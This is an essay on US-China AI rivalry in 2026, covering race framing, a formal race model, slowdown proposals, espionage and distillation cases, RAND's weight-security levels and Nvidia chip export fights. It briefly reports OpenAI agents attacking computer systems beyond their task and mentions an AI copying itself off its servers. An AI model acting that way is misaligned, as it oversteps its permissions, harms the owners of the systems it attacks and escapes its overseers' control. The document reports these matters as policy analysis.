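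The main objection is that talk of rivalry makes both countries hurry. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made it in 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the harm of a race from the harm of describing AI development as one, which can occur even if nobody is seriously racing yet. Politicians who believe the description have a reason to skip safety rules, and governments abroad have a reason to start competing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh urged AI researchers to describe the field in ways that leave more room for cooperation.

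Aschenbrenner's essay is a good example of what they feared. He writes repeatedly about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AI that matches humans. So in June 2024, he saw China more as a potential serious competitor than a current one. He responded by announcing publicly, where Chinese officials could read it, that the winner of the race would have complete military dominance.

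On the other hand, Beijing had set its goal of leading the world in AI long before *Situational Awareness*, and it would surely have noticed ChatGPT even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing. Nobody has shown how much Chinese investment was a response to American rhetoric. The chip controls probably mattered more, since they affected Chinese companies directly.

The effect on American opinion is a little easier to study. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser mentions research which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against shared threats. The adviser concedes that the research was about the public, not the leaders who make the decisions.

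Critics also doubt that a large lead would be safe. In *The Race to What?*, a post in his newsletter on AI and education, Bauschard (2026) warns that a huge American lead could look to China "like a closing window" and tempt it to move against Taiwan or the American AI industry. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI could escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

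### A model of the race

Both sides of this dispute could be right, because a policy can lengthen the lead and also make the rival more desperate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple way to weigh the two effects. It was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when the race was still hypothetical.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

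A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the losers don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team wins unless it is so careful that the runner-up can overtake it by taking more risk. Call the capability gap between them Δ and the leader's safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is also the probability that its AI works, and so its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. Staying behind is at least as good if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

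The table applies this formula to an invented case.

| | Capability gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls widen the gap | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls widen the gap and rhetoric doubles enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In this example, controls alone make the world safer, but controls combined with hostile rhetoric make it more dangerous than if Washington had done nothing. The controls widen the gap by half, so they still help if enmity rises by less than half, to below 0.75. In general, a policy makes the leader safer if it increases the gap by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. However, nobody knows how to measure enmity between governments on this scale.

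Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the runner-up's enmity limits the leader because the runner-up decides whether to gamble. If America leads, a hostile speech in Washington matters in the model mainly because of how it affects Beijing. Aschenbrenner's offer of shared benefits and noninterference should lower Chinese enmity, but his promise of total American dominance should raise it.

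The identity of the runner-up also matters. In 2026 the closest competitors of the leading American AI companies were other American companies. If OpenAI is just behind Anthropic, holding back a Chinese company in fourth or fifth place does little to widen Anthropic's lead. This is a serious weakness in the argument that a national lead buys time. A country can use its lead only if its companies agree to slow down or its government makes them.

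The model does support one reason safety advocates give for export controls, that fewer competitors are safer. If each team's capability is random within the same range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The model offers less support for chip tracking and model testing, which give rival governments better information about each other. In it, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team can tell that a rival is close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder, and agreements could take the teams out of the race altogether.

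They deliberately left out a good deal, including uneven enmity, uncertain information, changes over time, and enmity above 1, which would describe people who would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. The model also omits theft and sabotage. Theft can erase the gap overnight. Sabotage gives the runner-up an alternative to cutting its own safety, and a wider gap might make it attack.

The model also doesn't show whether the enmity is justified. If a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship, a high level of enmity is accurate. It is hard to blame people who hold that view for saying so in public, though they should still expect it to make the race more dangerous.

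### The 2026 proposals to slow down

If a lead in AI is worth having because it lets a country slow down, the country should slow down at some point. In 2026, people at the leading American AI companies began to ask for such a slowdown.

In July, employees of those companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI systems that could soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. The published version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the number later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The letter does not mention China or chips. Its signers wrote only that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum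 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among the companies, none of which could risk slowing down alone.

In September, Amodei brought China back into the discussion with his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for acting now: AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He believed that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

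His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, with similar access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

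Amodei's plan limits the slowdown to the length of the American lead because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead, Bauschard reports. To widen that lead, he asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The Chinese state media article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his hope that these measures would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

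This is a less triumphant version of Aschenbrenner's argument, and it invites the same objection. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wants China's cooperation while also wanting to hold China back. The two aims are compatible if the restrictions make Beijing keener on a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

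In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and measures to pace the most capable models generally. He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also backs three bills on chip technology, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts, and thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

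By early December 2026, however, there was little sign that anyone had used America's lead to make time for safety. Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, who may catch problems but don't in themselves slow development. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, a writer who worries a great deal about AI catastrophe, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but objects that it is still racing towards superintelligence. OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release did slow it down, but they followed dangerous failures, including its agents breaking into other people's computers, and did not come from a decision that America was far enough ahead to slow down.

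Amodei has a fair explanation for the delay. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Even now, he proposes giving up only a modest part of America's lead. His November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If Parrack is right that America's research lead is only a few months, two or three such waits could use it up, unless American developers' extra compute lets them regain the time in between.

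## Chinese espionage cases and the campaign to secure AI labs

A lead of a few months matters little if a rival can copy the leading model. The AI safety advocates and China hawks who want stronger protection for model weights mostly cite the same cases. A Google engineer copied files about AI chips, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages, and Chinese companies asked American models millions of questions. No one took the weights of a frontier model in any of these cases.

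### Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his indictment in March 2024. According to the announcement, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors said he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which Google's leak-detection software did not flag.

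The evidence at trial came to more than 2,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes designs for Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. These would help a company build a better data centre, but the company would still have to train its own model.

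Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors he could copy and modify Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He spent five months in China while still on Google's payroll. In December 2023, when he was in China again, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make him appear to be at work.

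Google found the uploads partly by luck, about nineteen months after they began. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google officials learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. They locked his laptop, searched his network history and discovered what he had copied.

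In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Seven months later Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

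Each theft count carried up to ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison, less a day, and about $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three related entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

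The former Google engineer's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Whatever he meant to do with them, an employee whom Google described as junior kept copies of its supercomputer designs for over a year without anyone noticing, which is a good reason to worry about insiders. But the case is poor evidence of an operation by the Chinese state because, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, a Chinese company is not the Chinese government. The January verdict should no longer be cited as proof of such an operation.

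### OpenAI's messages and Aschenbrenner's memo

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

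If OpenAI was right about that, China had nothing to do with the breach. Advocates still cite it because a Chinese spy might have got in the same way, and because the company decided on its own that it was not a national security matter.

Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign powers. After what he called a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to board members. He said human resources then gave him a warning and told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

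OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the official reason was that he had shared a document about preparing for human-level AI with three outside researchers, but that managers told him they had fired him, instead of warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told the Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 breach before he joined. If so, a different incident made him write to the board, and he did not describe it.

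### Distillation

Chinese companies can also learn from an American model without breaking into its owner's computers or taking its weights. In distillation, they ask the American model a large number of questions and train their own model on the answers.

Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic told senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

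Anthropic published larger figures in September. They cover periods of different lengths, so the table adds a rough daily average to the numbers in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
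| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, but it isn't the only accuser. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, named six Chinese companies, including the first four in the table. The agencies said firms in China had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

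*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese AI expert who says that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Fortune (2026) also asked what counts as standard industry practice. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, which AI companies use all the time to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

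How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation is less clear, because nobody has published a measurement of how much worse their models would be without it. Just Security puts America's share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. It cites a suggestion from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get close to American models with so much less compute. Hawks care because distillation would then be a way around the chip controls. Anthropic also gave safety advocates a reason to care, arguing that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

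The problem may also be easier to fix than it looks from the numbers. In October, Anthropic said that in early results its new defences had cut the amount of data distillers got by 90% to 99%.

### Has China stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that China has stolen the weights of an American AI model. The known leaks of model weights had other causes. Someone posted Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, soon after Meta had shared it with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral blamed the leak of one of its models on a customer's employee.

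The lack of public reports is only modestly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND (2024), the think tank run by Jason Matheny, that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A spy agency that stole a model and used it privately would leave few traces for outsiders to find. Alibaba, at least, probably didn't have Claude's weights, since it would then have had little reason to put 151 million questions to Claude through other people's accounts.

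### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* is the reference both camps use when they discuss how secure an AI company should be. Its acknowledgements show how closely the camps worked together. RAND thanks Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior cybersecurity official.

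RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, grouped into nine categories. The methods include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, distillation, planting listening devices, bribery, blackmail and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a device. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals but within reach of governments. RAND warned that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, since a thief needs only one route.

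It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker and each including everything in the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, company spies and insiders | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
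| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a frontier model are so large. If they take up two terabytes and the computers holding them can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. Ding's 2,000 pages would take seconds or minutes to send at that rate.

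RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, extends the five levels to the methods and know-how behind a model, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation.

At Level 5, guards would supervise everyone who came near the weights, and the company would inspect devices constantly. It would write its own software and make its own hardware, or buy them only from extremely reliable suppliers. If the isolated system broke down, engineers could not plug in a laptop to fix it. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level, that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies.

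The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought Level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. RAND describes what each level would take but doesn't say which one a company needs, so the levels alone don't determine how much money or speed a company should give up for security.

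### What the companies say they have done

The companies' own documents place their security well below Level 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. It designed these mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not a state programme that targeted Anthropic specifically. A few days earlier, it had also excluded some insiders from the threats the controls were meant to stop, namely those who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. The controls roughly correspond to RAND's Level 3, but with a large gap in protection against insiders.

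Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's Level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, Level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and Level 4 for models that could automate it. It adds that one company's precautions achieve much less if its competitors don't take them too. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists practices such as layered defences but doesn't name a RAND level.

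In its July 2026 report, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of data centre requirements for the highest level, appeared in 2026. None of these documents describes a company that could reliably keep out a determined Chinese intelligence operation.

### From the cases to policy

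In July 2024, soon after the Times reported the OpenAI breach, five senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked how the company would stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models. Separately, they asked whether it would keep its promise to spend a fifth of its compute on safety research. That October, President Biden told the intelligence agencies to treat foreign operations against American AI companies as a top priority and to warn the companies about them.

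The Trump administration kept the focus on foreign theft. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing office, to help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. It also called for data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states, a standard close to RAND's Level 5, but these were for military and intelligence work, not for the companies' own training.

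Two China hawks in Congress, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act in June 2025, when they led the House select committee on China. It would have the NSA write a security playbook for AI whose theft would gravely threaten the country. The bill's examples include models that match experts in making biological weapons and models that can improve themselves, which are the dangers AI safety advocates talk about most.

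Congress put a version of the playbook into the defence law of December 2025. The playbook is guidance, so companies may ignore it. In the same law, Congress directed the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys, and these requirements could become binding on its suppliers.

Distillation then gave the companies a reason to go to Congress themselves. Anthropic sent its June 2026 letter about Alibaba to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. In the letter, Anthropic warned of help for China's army and of "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", Lawfare reports. Anthropic presented distillation as a security threat, but it also wants to protect its product. The White House has also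 accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, The Next Web reports.

The federal government has thus mostly accused Chinese AI companies and offered help to American ones, while asking little of them in return. California imposed a firmer obligation with SB 53, a 2025 law that Encode co-sponsored and that makes large developers publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Its supporters mainly cited the risk of catastrophe, and the requirement covers protection against thieves of any nationality.

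### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

Critics fear that efforts to stop Chinese spies will end up targeting Chinese scientists, as they say happened under the Justice Department's China Initiative. The department started the programme in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding ties to China, for example on grant forms. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants.

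Some of the best-known cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. A month later Matthew Olsen, the department's national security chief, ended the initiative. He said he had found no bias in its cases but that it had created a harmful perception of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States and reported in 2023 that 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers.

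Driving such people away would hurt American AI, so hawks have reason to worry as well. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Those who leave could join China's large AI research community. EconoTimes cites a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at a major AI conference in 2025, in which 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

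Defenders of lab security reply that good controls do not depend on where anyone was born. This is largely true of RAND's Level 3, because if no employee can copy the weights alone, a company has less need to guess which employees might try to steal them. The reply is weaker at Level 5, which calls for protecting the weights as strongly as top-secret intelligence. Access to such intelligence normally requires American citizenship, and an AI company that adopted the same rule would have to shut out many of its researchers.

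### Secrecy, and what security leaves out

A company that guards its secrets better may also be harder for outsiders to check. At Level 4, RAND would have the company put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. A rule against leaks can lead a company to fire someone who is trying to make it safer. Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets better, and he says it fired him for showing a safety document to outsiders.

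RAND proposes guarding the weights much more closely than the use of the model. Outside testers can find many dangerous abilities by questioning a model through an interface that does not allow copying. But some research on a model's inner workings requires the weights themselves. Companies would have to let those researchers work on their premises, as Amodei has proposed for outside evaluators, and could then choose whom to let in.

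Securing the weights is not enough to make a model safe, because a company can guard them perfectly and still sell the model to someone who misuses it, or lose control of the model. RAND's report does not cover misuse by paying customers. Supporters of lab security reply that theft would undo every other precaution.

Safety advocates could add that some of the same controls would help against the model itself. A limit on outgoing data slows down both a spy and an AI system that tries to copy itself to another computer. But the company would have to plan for this and keep the controls out of the model's reach. RAND's five classes of attacker are all human, so they do not cover this case.

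## The fights over Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales to China

A Chinese company that copies an American model still needs chips to run it. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but it allowed them in July and allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in December. AI safety advocates and China hawks opposed both approvals without success. China still received far fewer of these chips than the administration was willing to allow, mostly because the Chinese government rejected them.

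### A ban, a reversal and a 15% share

The restrictions looked secure in early 2025. When the White House asked for advice on its AI strategy in March, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In its reply, Anthropic asked the White House to extend the restrictions to the H20.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The rule also covered any other chip with memory or links as fast as the H20's, and officials said they wanted to keep such chips out of Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use. By 17 April its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Beijing (Tam and Tam, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*, 2025).

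Washington was negotiating with China at the time over tariffs and rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and many weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. In June, when Nvidia dropped China from its financial forecasts, Fortune (2025) reported that the US might loosen its chip controls in exchange for better access to those metals. Huang was also lobbying Trump in person. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences.

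Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration had used the April ban on H20 sales as leverage in the trade talks, though hawks had supported the ban as a security measure.

In August, Trump said he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from the H20 in China in exchange for allowing the sales, and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any rule requiring the payment.

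The government would have collected very little anyway. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features, and in September it told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. That month Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

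### Why memory speed matters

Trump and his critics had different uses in mind for the H20. Trump called it obsolete, while his critics considered it one of the most useful chips China could buy.

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and does about two calculations with each weight. The table shows how long each step would take for a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, or 70 gigabytes, based on Nvidia's specifications for memory speed and 8-bit arithmetic. It includes the H200's predecessor, the H100, which the US government has kept from China since 2022.

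| Chip | Reading the weights once | Arithmetic for one token | Answers it can write at once before arithmetic becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 17.5 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds | about 37 |
| H100 | 20.9 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds | about 295 |
| H200 | 14.6 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds | about 206 |

The H20 answers a single user faster than the H100, although it does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second, because both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory and the H20's memory is faster. A busy data centre uses each read of the model's weights to serve many users at once, which requires more arithmetic per read. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous answers, and the H200 at about 200. Real systems also have to read a separate record of each conversation, so memory speed matters more when conversations are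 long. The H20 does badly at training because a chip processes thousands of tokens together.

But training now involves generating a lot of text. To teach a model to reason, developers have it generate huge numbers of trial answers and reward the good ones, so a chip that is poor at the first stage of training can still help with the later ones. Anthropic argued in its March 2025 submission that the H20 was valuable for this kind of training because it was good at generating text.

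The H200 does far more arithmetic, so it is a good chip for both training and running models.

### The H200 and the 25% tariff

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the U.S. government would take 25% of the sales.

The export control office, BIS, turned this into a rule in January 2026, measuring chips by the same processing score it used in 2022. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold of 4,800. BIS said it would review chips case by case if they scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second. A standard Blackwell chip, which scores about 36,000 and has memory that runs at 8 terabytes a second, stayed under the presumption of denial.

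The licensing rules required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, the buyer to show that it would keep them from military users, and the exporter to certify that American customers would not have to wait longer. For any given chip, Nvidia could send China at most half as much computing power as it sold in the United States. Feith (2026), who had worked on technology policy in Trump's National Security Council and opposed the sales, called the rules "relatively restrictive" in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

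The government also found a better way to collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the government now required the chips to enter the United States before going to China, charging a 25% tariff when they entered. Because this was a tax on imports, it avoided the most obvious legal objection to the 15% share, but it did not make the chips less useful to the Chinese army.

### Beijing's limits

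By April 2026, China had received no H200s, according to Feith. Reuters reported in May that the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Two months later, deliveries were still negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about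 10,000 each.

Beijing's reluctance applied to only some of Nvidia's products. According to the same story, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to meet the export rules. The cards had a combined list price of over $35 billion.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before over an affair that, according to press reports, had exposed Nvidia to security risks. Beijing called the allegations smears. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) reports that the board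 reinstated him on 23 November and that Trump took credit for persuading them.

At the start of December 2026, Washington still allowed H200 sales in principle, but Beijing was still blocking most of them, and Nvidia had told investors it was not shipping any.

### Who objected, and in what words

Twenty former officials and security experts wrote to Lutnick on 28 July 2025 to ask him to reverse the H20 decision. Some had served in Trump's first administration, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. They called the sales "a strategic misstep that endangers the United States' economic and military edge" in AI. They also disputed that the H20 was outdated, arguing that it ran models better than the H100.

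John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, had already written to Lutnick that the H20 "far surpasses China's indigenous capability". Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's top Democrat, was more scathing about the 15% share, saying that export controls were neither bargaining chips nor "casino chips". When Trump approved the H200, Moolenaar warned Nvidia that China would copy the chip, mass-produce it and try to put the company out of business.

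Nearly all of these objections concern China's army, China's industry or America's lead. Americans for Responsible Innovation has used similar language in the press. When safety advocates write for each other, they usually add that slowing China could give time to developers who are more careful. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the 2022 controls, arguing that OpenAI and DeepMind at least took the risk of extinction seriously.

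Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used both arguments. In a television interview at Davos in January 2026, a week after the BIS rule, he called the H200 sales crazy and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A few days later he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, which argues that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. By July he was stating his position as a flat rule. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in a policy statement quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

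The two arguments are compatible, and Amodei made both openly. But they have different implications for American companies. A senator who has heard only that chips would help the Chinese army has no reason to object if Anthropic or OpenAI uses the lead from export controls to develop AI faster.

Someone who fears superintelligence could also favour the sales. If the only safe course is an international pause, hostile measures may make it harder to reach one. A bigger American lead would also make it harder for Washington to accept equal terms. This argument depends on a pause being achievable. It also depends on Beijing treating chip sales as a sign of goodwill, and its response to the H20 gave little reason to expect that.

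### Nvidia's case for Chinese dependence

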